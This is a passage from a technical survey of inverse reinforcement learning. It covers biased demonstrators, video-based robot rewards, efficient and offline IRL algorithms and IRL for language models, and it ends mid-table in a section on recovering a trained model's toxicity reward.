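Their second result rules out such cases by requiring the log-probability of every action to curve downward in the reward weights θ, by at least some amount c. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as a weight grows must not become attractive again later. Then

E‖θ̂ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(true policy ‖ assumed policy)],

where θ̂ is the estimate, θ\* the truth and KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A better model of people therefore guarantees a tighter bound on the error in the reward.

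The bound can still be loose enough to matter. For the earlier driver who wrongly believes that B takes 16 minutes, a model that assumes correct beliefs has a divergence of only 0.04 but estimates the toll weight at less than half its true size. Hong and colleagues, however, found that small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the reward in their experiments with simulated biases and with people playing Lunar Lander.

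In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated people with known biases by altering parts of the Bellman equation. An optimist, for example, overestimates the probability of good outcomes, and a myopic person discounts the future too heavily. They found that the usual assumption, which treats systematically biased people as merely noisy, could give worse estimates than ignoring their behavior and keeping the prior. Knowing the type of bias, even without its exact strength, was enough to do better than the noisy model.

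Biased behavior was often more informative than perfect behavior when the program knew the bias. In small random MDPs with 64 possible rewards, Chan and colleagues found this for every bias they tried, at some strength, except a distorted perception of gains and losses. An optimal driver takes A every day whether a toll is worth one minute or three, so the trips don't show which value is right. A driver who makes softmax errors takes B more often as tolls matter more, so the frequency of each choice shows how much a toll is worth. Chan and colleagues give a similar example on a highway, where a far-sighted driver merges the same way however much they like speed, but a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake on the wrong side.

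Inferring a person's values from flawed demonstrations requires knowing how that person is biased. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that a person's values cannot be separated from their errors by observing behavior alone.

### Demonstrations without actions

A video of someone cooking shows what happened to the onions but not the commands sent to the cook's muscles. The simplest remedy is to infer the missing actions. In behavioral cloning from observation, the learner first acts at random, and a network is trained on that experience to infer the action taken between two successive observations. The network then labels the demonstration with actions, and the learner is trained to imitate them. In the T-REX experiments, this method scored below the average demonstration in every Atari game.

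Adversarial methods can learn without seeing the demonstrator's actions. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, gave GAIL's discriminator pairs of successive states instead of state-action pairs. The learner must produce the same state changes as the demonstrator, using whatever actions it can. Like GAIL, the method yields a policy but no reusable reward.

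Adversarial imitation also needs the demonstrations to look like the learner's own recordings. If the demonstrations come from a ceiling camera and the learner's camera is on its head, the discriminator can tell them apart by the angle alone, however well the learner performs. Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever (2017) addressed this in *Third-Person Imitation Learning* by adding a second classifier, trained to identify the viewpoint from the discriminator's internal features, and training those features to make it fail. The features should then describe the behavior rather than the viewpoint. They tested this only on simple simulated tasks, such as balancing a pendulum, with changed camera angles and colors.

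Learning from a demonstrator with a different body is harder, because the right movements differ too. A long stick can sweep three blocks into a corner at once, while a short one has to push them in one by one. Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *XIRL*, used videos of differently shaped agents doing the same task to train a network φ that maps frames from the same stage of the task to nearby points. Starting from a frame in one video, the training procedure finds the closest frame in another, then the closest frame to that one back in the first video, and adjusts φ so that this last frame matches the starting frame. The goal g is the average of φ over the videos' final frames, and the reward falls as the distance between φ(s) and g grows. An agent with a new shape can then use this reward to learn movements that suit its body.

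XIRL infers a reward from demonstrations, but a limited one. Videos of the driver's trips on A and B end at the same office, so a program trained on this reward would learn to get there. The method is not designed to infer what the driver would give up to avoid a toll.

### Robot rewards from video in 2025 and 2026

More recent reward models also measure progress, but they use language instructions and much larger collections of robot video. In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a network on a small set of demonstrations and public robot data to predict how far along a task is. The demonstrations showed only successes, so the researchers played parts of the videos backward to imitate a robot undoing its work. The resulting reward let robots practice variations of tasks without new demonstrations. It performed twice as well as other methods in simulation and improved the policies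 of a real two-armed robot about fivefold.

Elapsed time is an unreliable measure of progress on long tasks, because one person may spend ten seconds flattening a shirt and another a minute. In *SARM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) had people mark the stages of each demonstration and trained a model to predict the stage and the progress within it. They then used these predictions to give more weight to the useful parts of the demonstrations during cloning. The robot folded a flattened T-shirt in 83% of attempts and a crumpled one in 67%, compared with 8% and 0% with ordinary cloning.

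Both models learn their reward from demonstrations, but they assume that the demonstrator is always getting closer to the goal, and SARM also needs the human labels. Neither model explains why a demonstrator chose one way of doing the task over another.

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) is further from IRL, because its models learn to reproduce scores for how well a video matches an instruction. Its training data come from large collections of real robot recordings, which mostly show successes, so the group made examples of failure by cutting videos short or pairing them with the wrong instructions. Their models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, scored short tasks more accurately than much larger general-purpose models, but no model they tested was reliable across all tasks. A real robot trained with the larger model's scores learned better than with scores from Google's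 Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but not as well as with scores from a person.

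## Avoiding repeated reinforcement learning and using fixed data, from 2021

An IRL method that plans afresh for every candidate reward has a total cost of roughly

reward updates × sweeps per solution × |A||S|².

Suppose a problem has four actions and 10,000 states, any of which can follow any other. One sweep of the Bellman equation takes 400 million operations. With γ = 0.99, a sweep may remove only 1% of the remaining error, so reducing the error a thousandfold can take about 690 sweeps. Doing this for each of 1,000 reward updates takes 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations, or more than seven hours on a computer that does ten billion per second. With only one sweep per update, all 1,000 updates would take 40 seconds.

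The computation grows quickly as variables are added. A robot arm with six joint angles, each rounded to one of ten values, has a million states, and a single sweep with four actions takes 4 × 10¹² operations. Neural networks avoid listing the states, but each solution then requires a lot of practice. Guided cost learning and GAIL had already replaced full solutions with small policy improvements, although this made GAIL's training unstable.

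### Learning Q-values and reading off the reward

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, searched over Q-values instead of rewards. Any set of soft Q-values determines a policy, through softmax choice, and also a reward, through the soft Bellman equation solved for r:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)], where V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)).

As in ValueWalk, reading off the reward requires no planning. IQ-Learn chooses Q to maximize

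E_E[r − r²/(4α)] − (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)],

where E_E is the discounted average over demonstrated steps and s₀ is the starting state. The objective favors Q-values under which the demonstrations earn nearly as much as the best policy could, and the squared term discourages large rewards. It is concave in Q, so a single maximization replaces the contest between reward and policy. (With a neural network, it is no longer concave in the network's weights.) When actions are continuous, the sum inside V becomes an integral that is hard to compute, so IQ-Learn also trains a policy to approximate the softmax.

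With demonstrations alone, Garg and colleagues replace the starting-state term with the average of V(s) − γV(s′) over demonstrated steps. The objective then simplifies to

E_E[Q(s, a) − V(s)] − E_E[r²]/(4α).

Because Q − V is the log probability of the demonstrated action, offline IQ-Learn is behavioral cloning plus a penalty on squared rewards. Adding the same number to every Q-value in a state leaves the policy unchanged but alters the reward by potential shaping. Behavioral cloning alone doesn't determine which of these rewards to choose. The penalty selects the one with the smallest squared values, though the true reward may well be different.

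Given one demonstration, IQ-Learn scored 5,227 on the simulated humanoid, where the expert scored 5,313 and GAIL 233. It also reached expert level at Space Invaders from 20 demonstrations, using only the screen as input. On the hopper, its rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.99. But Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the rewards depend on the dynamics, which makes them hard to transfer.

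### Updating the policy and the reward together

Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, kept an explicit reward network. Their method, ML-IRL, repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the soft Q-values of the current policy under the current reward.
2. Replace the policy with a softmax over those Q-values.
3. Sample one demonstration and one trajectory from the new policy.
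4. Change the reward slightly, so that it rises along the demonstration and falls along the learner's trajectory.

The policy is never fully optimal for the current reward, so the direction of step 4 is slightly wrong. Zeng and colleagues showed that this error stays small if the reward changes slowly. Each policy update shrinks the gap between the current and optimal soft Q-values by a factor of γ, and each reward update widens it slightly. If one reward update moves the optimal Q-values by at most 0.01 and γ = 0.9, their bound implies that the gap settles at no more than 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2.

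They proved that over K updates, with suitable step sizes, both the average policy error and the average squared gradient fall in proportion to 1/√K. When the reward is linear in its features, weights with zero gradient are the best weights, but when the reward is a neural network, they may only be at a local optimum or a flat spot. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) gives guarantees for a single-loop method with neural network rewards if the network is wide enough.

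The explicit reward helped with transfer when Zeng and colleagues repeated Fu and colleagues' disabled-ant test. A policy trained on ML-IRL's state-only reward scored 188, compared with 130 for adversarial IRL, −1 for IQ-Learn and 320 for the true reward.

### Limiting each change to the reward

A gradient step can overshoot and make the demonstrations less likely than before. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, looked for updates that never do this. Let ℓ(θ) be the log-likelihood of the expert's behavior under reward weights θ. Computing it exactly requires the optimal policy for θ, so they hold the old policy fixed and use

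ℓ_old(θ) = J(expert, θ) − J(old policy, θ),

where J is the expected total reward plus entropy. At the old weights this approximation has the same value and slope as ℓ. Elsewhere,

ℓ(θ) ≥ ℓ_old(θ) − Cε,

where ε is the largest change in the reward of any state-action pair. Choosing θ to maximize the right-hand side therefore cannot lower the likelihood.

The theorem is much weaker than it sounds. For four actions, γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the formula for C gives about 281,000, while changing the reward by at most ε can raise ℓ_old by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 20ε. The penalty always exceeds the gain, so the best update under the rule is to leave the reward unchanged. The guarantee also assumes an exactly optimal policy at every step, which brings back the inner loop.

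The practical algorithm, PIRO, uses an adjustable penalty instead of C. The penalty rises for the next update if the reward has moved further than a target distance, and falls if it has moved much less. Between reward updates, PIRO improves the policy with a few rounds of soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning method with an entropy bonus. Chen and colleagues compared PIRO with earlier methods, using one demonstration per task.

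| | Behavioral cloning | GAIL | IQ-Learn | ML-IRL | PIRO | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,632 | 997 | 3,590 | 5,383 | 5,967 | 5,926 |
| Humanoid | 418 | 508 | 1,848 | 5,573 | 5,955 | 5,501 |
| Hopper | 1,034 | 3,536 | 3,425 | 3,316 | 3,362 | 3,633 |
| Ant in a large maze | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 11.5 |
| Seconds per iteration | – | 3–14 | 7–57 | 93–166 | 96–178 | – |

PIRO's clearest advantage was in the mazes, although its training fluctuated there too. On the standard bodies, ML-IRL was already close to the expert. IQ-Learn scored 1,848 on the humanoid, far below the 5,227 reported in its own paper. Zeng and colleagues had also found IQ-Learn's training unstable, and they used its published scores where they could not match them.

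### Starting from demonstrated states

Most of the work in the inner loop is exploration. For example, a tree with three branches at every junction and 20 junctions from the root to each leaf has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, paths. If the current reward is zero except at one leaf, a learner that always starts at the root may have to try most of these paths before it finds any reward. The IRL method then changes the reward, and the learner may have to search again.

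In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) used the demonstrations to choose where the learner starts exploring. If the demonstrated path ends at the rewarding leaf, the learner can start at the last junction on that path and try its three branches. It then moves back one junction, tries the three branches there, and follows what it has already learned to the end. Working back through all 20 junctions to the root takes 3 × 20 = 60 trials.

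The group's full algorithm, MMDP, works backward like this but has to cope with random outcomes and an unknown reward. At each time step, it places the learner in demonstrated states, tries random actions, and lets the policies already trained for later steps finish the task. It then picks the policy for that step that compares best with the expert under the least favorable reward. Swamy and colleagues proved that ordinary IRL can need on the order of |A|^T interactions for a task of T steps, while MMDP needs at most on the order of

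(T³|A|²/ε²) log(|Π||F|/δ)

for each of the T steps, where |Π| and |F| are the numbers of candidate policies and rewards, ε is the error allowed and δ the probability of failure. Leaving the logarithm aside, doubling the length of the task multiplies the bound by 16, whereas it squares the number of paths in the tree.

The drawback is that errors can compound. The learner practices from states the expert reached, not from those its own mistakes would lead to, so an average training error of ε can grow to a total of up to εT², as in behavioral cloning. Unlike in cloning, though, the learner sees the consequences of its actions during training. In one of the paper's examples, the expert walks along the middle of three rows, and the goal is to avoid the bottom row. Suppose the learner's policy for step 2 sometimes slips down a row. With MMDP, the learner discovers this in training and moves up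 at step 1, so that a slip only returns it to the middle row. A learner trained by cloning walks straight ahead like the expert and sometimes ends up in the bottom row.

FILTER, a practical version, mixes starts from demonstrated states with ordinary ones to limit compounding error. But a robot or car can't simply be placed in the middle of a maneuver. In *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024) therefore kept the ordinary starting states and trained the learner's Q-values on a mixture of its own experience and the demonstrations. They proved that a learner that does as well as the expert on average over the sequence of rewards will do nearly as well as the expert under the true reward, so it doesn't have to find the best policy for each reward in the sequence.

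The hybrid methods needed much less practice than FILTER and IQ-Learn on several control tasks. The results were less impressive in the PIRO comparison, where FILTER scored −376 on the ant task and HyPE, one of the hybrid methods, scored 2,801. That comparison gave each method a single demonstration, and such scores depend heavily on who runs the baselines.

### Training each part once

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the alternation between reward and policy in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*. Their method, LFIRL, starts with a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into an action through many small corrections. To make those corrections, the network learns the slope of log π(a | s), the direction in which an action becomes more typical of the expert. Under softmax choice with σ = 1, this is also the slope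 of the Q-value, because log π = Q − V and V does not depend on the action.

Suppose a driver's steering angle in a certain bend is normally distributed around 10 degrees with a standard deviation of 2. At angle a, the slope of log π is −(a − 10)/4, so Q must be −(a − 10)²/8 plus some unknown number for that bend. LFIRL proceeds in three stages:

1. Train a Q-network whose slopes match those of the diffusion policy and which ranks demonstrated actions slightly above nearby ones. Then estimate V from it.
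2. Estimate the unknown number b(s) for each state, and add it to the Q-values.
3. Compute the reward from r = Q − γV(s′), and fit a network to it.

The second stage is potential shaping again. LFIRL sets the value of finished tasks to zero and otherwise favors small rewards, much as IQ-Learn does. Leaving out b(s) made results worse on every task tested, so the choice of b(s) matters in practice, though it cannot be confirmed from the demonstrations.

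The group compared training times and the correlation between recovered and true rewards, giving every method the same number of steps.

| Method | Hours, small maze | Hours, kitchen robot | Hours, hand turning a pen | Average correlation, six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial IRL | 1.4 | 9.6 | 4.8 | 0.66 |
| IQ-Learn | 6.9 | 13.7 | 14.9 | 0.53 |
| ML-IRL | 9.8 | 18.4 | 18.5 | 0.69 |
| LFIRL, including the diffusion policy | 0.4 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 0.77 |

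The fastest of the eight methods compared with LFIRL took 1.4, 3.3 and 3.8 hours on these three tasks, so LFIRL was about two or three times as fast. IQ-Learn and ML-IRL both took longer than adversarial IRL here, although both were designed to save computation. LFIRL did worse with fewer demonstrations because it learns slopes only around demonstrated actions. It also needs a second set of recordings, made by a simple reference policy.

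### Learning from fixed data

LFIRL never acts in the environment during training, which is essential in fields such as medicine, where a half-trained policy could hurt someone. The danger is that mistaken guesses about what is missing from the data go uncorrected.

Suppose a toll-free tunnel was open during the driver's ten trips, but the driver never used it. The tunnel takes 15 minutes, but a dynamics model trained on other roads predicts 5. An IRL method that relies on this model will infer that the driver hates tunnels, since the driver passed up what looks like a fast route. The opposite error can occur if a reward network with no data on tunnels happens to give them a high reward, because a planner will then choose routes through them. An online learner would drive through the tunnel, and the next reward update would lower the tunnel's reward. An offline learner can't test the tunnel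 this way, so its planner can keep exploiting the error.

Zeng's group published an offline version of ML-IRL in 2023 that learns a model of the dynamics and subtracts a penalty where the model is uncertain. One way to measure uncertainty is to train several models and see how much they disagree. If their estimates of the tunnel's travel time differ by 8 minutes, a penalty of that size makes the tunnel count as 13 minutes. Route A takes 10 minutes plus a toll worth about 1.7 minutes, so the driver's choice no longer implies a dislike of tunnels. But too large a penalty would hide a real dislike. Another method, CLARE, applies the caution to the reward instead of the policy. In the LFIRL comparison, the average correlation with the true reward was 0.47 for offline ML-IRL and 0.54 for CLARE, against 0.69 for ML-IRL with access to the environment.

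GLADIUS, the 2025 estimator by Kang and colleagues, does not model the dynamics. It trains a Q-network to predict the recorded actions and sets the level of the Q-values by requiring the anchor action's Q-value to satisfy the soft Bellman equation.

Checking that equation with recorded steps is hard because randomness in the next state adds to the measured error. Rawat and Rust show that the average squared difference between Q(s, a) and r + γV(s′) equals the squared Bellman error plus γ² times the variance of V(s′). If a road leads to a state worth 0 half the time and −10 otherwise, the variance is 25, so even the correct Q-values have an average squared difference of 25γ². A network trained to minimize this average can lower it by giving the two states values that are too close together. GLADIUS trains another network to predict the average of V(s′) so that it can subtract the variance.

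Kang and colleagues' convergence result relies on the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the gradient can be zero only at a global minimum. Gradient training can then reach the best solution even though the problem isn't convex. The data must still include the anchor action in all the relevant situations. In Zurcher's records, for instance, replacement would be a poor anchor at low mileages because he almost never replaced an engine there.

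### When IRL needs fewer demonstrations than cloning

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved an error bound for maximum causal entropy IRL that falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. They measured error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's distribution over whole trajectories and the learned policy's. Earlier bounds for IRL fell in proportion to 1/√n, so cutting the bound to a tenth took 100 times as many demonstrations, compared with ten times under the new rate.

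They assume that the learner has access to the MDP, that the demonstrations are independent, and that the reward is a weighted sum of d bounded features. They also assume that n is large enough and that any change in the weights changes the behavior, which rules out features that merely produce potential shaping. The demonstrations do not have to cover every state, and the expert does not have to fit the model exactly. If no weights reproduce the expert's behavior, the error approaches a small multiple of the lowest error that any weights could achieve.

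If the model is correct and outcomes are certain, the average divergence is about d/(2n) by standard large-sample theory, where d is the number of free parameters and n is the number of trips. A model of a driver who cares about minutes and tolls has two weights, so 100 trips give an average divergence of 0.01. A cloning program that learns a separate probability for each of three turns at 100 junctions has 200 free parameters, so by the same rule it needs 10,000 trips to reach that divergence.

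But cloning doesn't have to use a separate number for every turn. Foster and colleagues' analysis gives the same d/n rate for a cloned softmax policy with d features, so which method has the advantage depends on whether the reward or the policy has the shorter description. For example, a driver who follows the signs to the center has a very short policy. If the signs send traffic the long way round, no weights on minutes and tolls will reproduce that policy, however many trips the program sees.

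IRL also has an advantage when the goal is to earn a high reward rather than to copy the expert exactly. Abbeel and Ng showed that if the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features, a learner that matches the expert's feature expectations earns the same expected reward, so it can ignore other details of the expert's behavior.

When outcomes are random, the likelihood of the recorded actions and the feature-matching objective agree on average, but in a finite sample they differ depending on which outcomes happened to occur. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the feature-matching objective remains convex, while the likelihood in general does not. They expect that maximizing the likelihood could make better use of the data, but nobody knows whether an efficient algorithm can maximize it.

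The benchmark results look far more favorable to IRL than the theory does. With one demonstration of the humanoid task, Zeng and colleagues report a score of 78 for behavioral cloning and 5,241 for ML-IRL with an action-dependent reward. But ML-IRL also trained in the simulator until it converged, and the comparison counts only demonstrations, not this extra training. This is fair when a person has to give each demonstration and simulations are easy to run. For a hospital with thousands of patient records and no reliable simulator, behavioral cloning is the natural starting point because it needs neither a model of the patients nor trial and error on them.

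## Inverse reinforcement learning for language models

Developers train language models mainly by behavioral cloning. The demonstrations are texts that people wrote, and the model learns to predict each next token, a word or part of a word. Supervised fine-tuning does the same with a smaller set of good answers to prompts. To apply IRL, researchers describe writing as an MDP. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the dynamics append that token to the text. If the state is "The capital of France is" and the action is "Paris", the next state is always "The capital of France is Paris".

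These dynamics are known and deterministic, but planning is still hard because with 50,000 possible tokens there are about 10⁹⁴ answers of 20 tokens. The text can only grow, so a model can't return to an earlier state after a mistake. No two states share a successor, so the condition under which adversarial IRL can separate reward from future value never holds. Under softmax choice without discounting, behavior reveals only the difference in total reward between complete answers to the same prompt. It can't show whether a three-token answer with a total reward of 6 earned 2 for each token or all 6 at the last one.

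### Comparisons as observed choices

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices with the Bradley–Terry loss. The language model then trains on that reward, with a penalty for drifting from its starting policy π₀. If σ is the weight on the penalty, the best policy for prompt x and answer y is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/σ) / Z(x),

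where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is softmax choice weighted by the starting policy. If an answer starts at 20% and its only rival at 80%, a reward advantage of 2 with σ = 1 raises the first answer to 65%.

Learning the reward model is IRL in that it infers a reward from observed choices. The person comparing answers takes the demonstrator's role, and the Bradley–Terry formula is the softmax choice model from economics, applied to two options. But this person judges answers instead of writing them, so the data contain no demonstration of the task. Each comparison is a single choice with no later consequences, so computing its likelihood requires no planning.

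Comparisons also leave the overall level of reward undetermined. Rewards of 5 and 4 predict the same choices as rewards of −5 and −6, so nobody can tell from the choices whether both answers were good or both were bad. This doesn't matter when answers are compared only with others to the same prompt, but it would matter if a program used the rewards to decide which questions to attempt. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that pooling people's choices can also produce preferences that no single reward function fits. If three people rank three answers as 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2, the majority prefers 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1.

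### Rewards from demonstrations

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used IQ-Learn, which searches over Q-values instead of rewards, to connect next-token training to IRL. They minimize

E_E[ −log π(a | s) + λ(V(s) + log π(a | s) − γV(s′))² ],

averaged over the demonstrations. As in offline IQ-Learn for control tasks, this is cloning plus a penalty on the squared reward, which is the expression in parentheses. With λ = 0, only next-token training remains.

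A language model's raw scores for the possible tokens serve as the Q-values. Next-token training does not constrain the overall level of these scores, but in Wulfmeier's method that level determines V, and the penalty ties V in each state to V in the next. Each token's training therefore depends on what follows it, and the method needs no separate value network.

Wulfmeier and colleagues tested models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters on summarization, school mathematics and translation. Compared with next-token training, their method gave small gains in quality and larger gains in diversity, measured by how little a model's answers overlapped. It also overfitted less on small datasets. For the largest model in the timing test, an update took 1,355 milliseconds, compared with 1,031 for next-token training. Letting the model learn from its own samples as well added about 1,800 milliseconds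 and increased diversity, but barely improved accuracy. They suggest that accuracy improved so little because a model that can't delete text has little chance to practice recovering from mistakes.

Rewards from the version with sampling correlated at 0.64 with a standard score for summaries, 0.43 with one for translations and 0.17 with correct answers in mathematics. Rewards from next-token training had correlations near zero. The summary and translation scores measure overlap with reference texts, so they only roughly measure what readers want.

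Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, kept an explicit reward and adapted maximum-likelihood IRL to fine-tuning. Each update contrasts a demonstrated answer with the model's own answer to the same prompt. Suppose three answers start out equally likely and the data contain only the third. Supervised fine-tuning eventually gives that answer all the probability. If rewards must lie between 0 and 2σ, the IRL method gives it 79% and divides the rest between the other two. Without this limit on rewards, the two methods would agree.

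In one test, the group trained only on the preferred answers from a set of comparisons. The IRL versions gave the preferred answers more probability than the rejected ones on new prompts, while fine-tuning did the opposite. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a version that used less compute and had no separate reward network raised the average score on six benchmarks from 59.48 to 61.03, although the score on the general knowledge test MMLU fell by about one point. SPIN, an existing method that trains a model to favor demonstrations over its own answers, reached an average of 61.02.

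It is not clear how much of this gain comes from IRL. Swamy and colleagues proved that, on average, a simplified version of SPIN makes the same updates as fine-tuning. A model's probabilities sum to 1, so pushing down answers drawn from the model has no net effect. Any improvement must come from what the simplified version leaves out, such as a nonlinear loss or the use of samples from an older copy of the model.

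A reward learned from demonstrations can also improve a model's answers without further training. *Inverse-RLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) trained a classifier by IRL and used it to pick the best of several sampled answers. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) built the reward from a few features of each answer, as early IRL methods did, to make it interpretable. A small discriminator learns which features distinguish the demonstrations from the model's own answers. The resulting reward improved results both when used to choose among answers and when used for further training.

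Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, proved that fine-tuning is a special case of inverse Q-learning. They extracted a reward for every token from a fine-tuned model, then used it to make the model better at following instructions. Such a reward always exists, because log π is a reward that fits any policy π. It is less clear why training on it should help, because it contains only information already in the model.

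### Why a detour through a reward can help

The same puzzle arises with comparisons. A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and answers sampled from the language model add none. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, writes the reward as σ log(π/π₀) plus a constant for each prompt, and fits the policy directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model. Swamy and colleagues proved that training a reward model first leads to the same policy as DPO if the reward models and policies can represent the same set of rewards and training finds the exact optimum.

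In practice, going through a learned reward worked better. The group trained models to summarize posts, using the same comparisons, starting model and DPO algorithm for both approaches. In the indirect approach, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the group ranked them with a learned reward, and the model trained on the best and worst. GPT-4o rated these models' summaries higher, and the gap in win rate stayed at 10 to 12 percentage points as the amount of data varied. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the sampled summaries barely helped, which suggests that extra samples alone don't explain the gap.

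Swamy and colleagues argue that learning a reward first helps when checking an answer is easier than generating one. In a maze, a program can learn from a few examples that good paths reach the exit without crossing walls, but to learn the policy directly it needs examples that show the right turn at every junction. Large neural networks also tend to learn simple functions from less data, even though they can represent complicated ones. Learning the reward first therefore limits the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward. This is the old argument that a reward can have a much shorter description than a policy.

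If the explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when checking is as hard as generating, and the group tested this in two ways. With two-word summaries, which need hardly any planning, training a reward model first improved the win rate by about one point at most. The group then scored summaries by word overlap with a hidden reference summary. A reward model that has learned this score must in effect contain the reference, and a model that contains the reference can write it out. Here training a reward model first didn't help at all, though a second round of direct training helped slightly, so there was still room to improve.

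The word-overlap result is the more convincing of the two, because two-word summaries may leave little room for any method to do better. If the explanation is right, the gap should also vanish with enough data, but it did not appear to shrink over the range tested. The group thinks summarization would need far more comparisons before the gap vanished.

### Reasoning without an answer checker

To train models to reason, developers often use an automatic checker that rewards correct final answers. No such checker exists for an essay or a financial analysis, though there are plenty of good examples. Training a model to imitate these examples is difficult because they usually omit the reasoning that led to them, so computing the probability of an expert's answer would require summing over every line of reasoning that could end in it.

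*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) avoids this sum by learning a reward for answers alone. Its method, RARO, trains one language model in two roles. The policy reasons and then answers. The critic sees an expert's answer and the policy's answer, unlabelled, reasons about them, and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The policy gets a reward of 1 if the critic picks its answer, and both roles get a partial reward for a tie. If the critic's reward for a tie is 0.55, it should pick an answer only when it is more than 55% sure, so it doesn't have to guess once the policy has become good. The critic also keeps training on old answers so that it doesn't forget how to spot earlier mistakes.

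The tests covered Countdown, DeepMath and poetry. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals 24. DeepMath is a set of harder mathematics problems. For poetry, GPT-5 judged the model's poems against the experts' poems.

| Method | Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | DeepMath, 7 billion | Poems preferred to the expert's, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
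| Starting model | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Repeated DPO, expert against own answers | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| Reward from the model's own probability of the expert's answer | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a checker | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

RARO nearly matched the checker on Countdown, where a critic can verify an answer with a little arithmetic. On DeepMath, where checking an answer can mean solving the whole problem, it stayed almost nine points behind. This pattern would be expected if learned rewards work best when checking is easy. During training, though, the critic always receives the expert's answer alongside the policy's, so it can declare a tie when they agree without solving the problem. Removing any one of the tie option, the side-by-side comparison, the critic's reasoning or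 the store of old answers lowered the smallest model's DeepMath score by about 3 to 6 points.

In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) learn a reward for the reasoning itself, so they need experts' written reasoning. They train a classifier to tell good reasoning from bad, and use its log-odds that the reasoning is good as the reward. The classifier could easily learn to recognize the expert's style instead, so they count the model's own solutions as good examples if they reach the expert's final answer, and add expert solutions with inserted errors to the bad examples.

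The experiments covered three models and three sets of questions, in mathematics, medicine and general science. The learned reward beat fine-tuning in seven of the nine combinations, counting the best of its three versions in each. On school mathematics, one model scored 85.8% with a single judgment at the end of each solution, 78.8% with a judgment every 15 tokens and 38.4% with one at every token, compared with 70.1% for fine-tuning. Detailed rewards were often worse for training, but they can also help find errors. The learned reward located the faulty step in a solution with up to 86.1% accuracy. Using it to choose among 16 sampled solutions raised accuracy by up to 17.4 points. The method doesn't need an outside checker, but it does compare final answers, a simple check that wouldn't work for tasks such as writing poetry.

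*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) again removes the need for expert reasoning. The only reward is a continuous score from a judge that learns from reference answers.

### Recovering the reward behind a trained model

Researchers can also apply IRL to a finished model to try to infer the reward its developers used. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used a known reward model to train models with 70 million and 410 million parameters to write less toxic text. They then paired toxic text from before this training with harmless text from after it, and fitted a reward that scored the harmless text higher by a margin.

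Judged against human labels, the recovered rewards classified comments as toxic or harmless with a reported accuracy of 84% for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. A detailed breakdown in the appendix implies lower figures, about 75% and 85%. More importantly, the larger model's recovered reward was a decent toxicity detector but a poor copy of the original reward model used in training, agreeing with it on only 72% of test comments. In about 15% of cases, the recovered reward agreed with the human label and the original did not.

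The group also retrained the starting models on the recovered rewards. The smaller model's rate of toxic output fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, close to the 6.7% that the original reward had produced. The larger model's rate fell to 22.3%, but this is weak evidence that the recovered reward works as well as the original, which had only lowered the rate from 23.7% to 22.2%. Rewards from different stages of the same IRL run classified comments about equally well but differed greatly in how strongly they punished toxic text or rewarded harmless text.

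Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, tried to reduce this ambiguity by focusing on pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. Their method, failure-aware IRL, adds a correction to the reward for these pairs and requires a clearer preference between the two texts. They used four models of 135 million to 410 million parameters, with 20,000 pairs for each. The table shows results for the 410-million-parameter model. An AUC of 1 means that every harmless text ranks above every toxic one, and the last column gives the distance from the original reward after removing differences of scale and level.

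| Method | AUC | Distance from the original reward |
|---|---|---|
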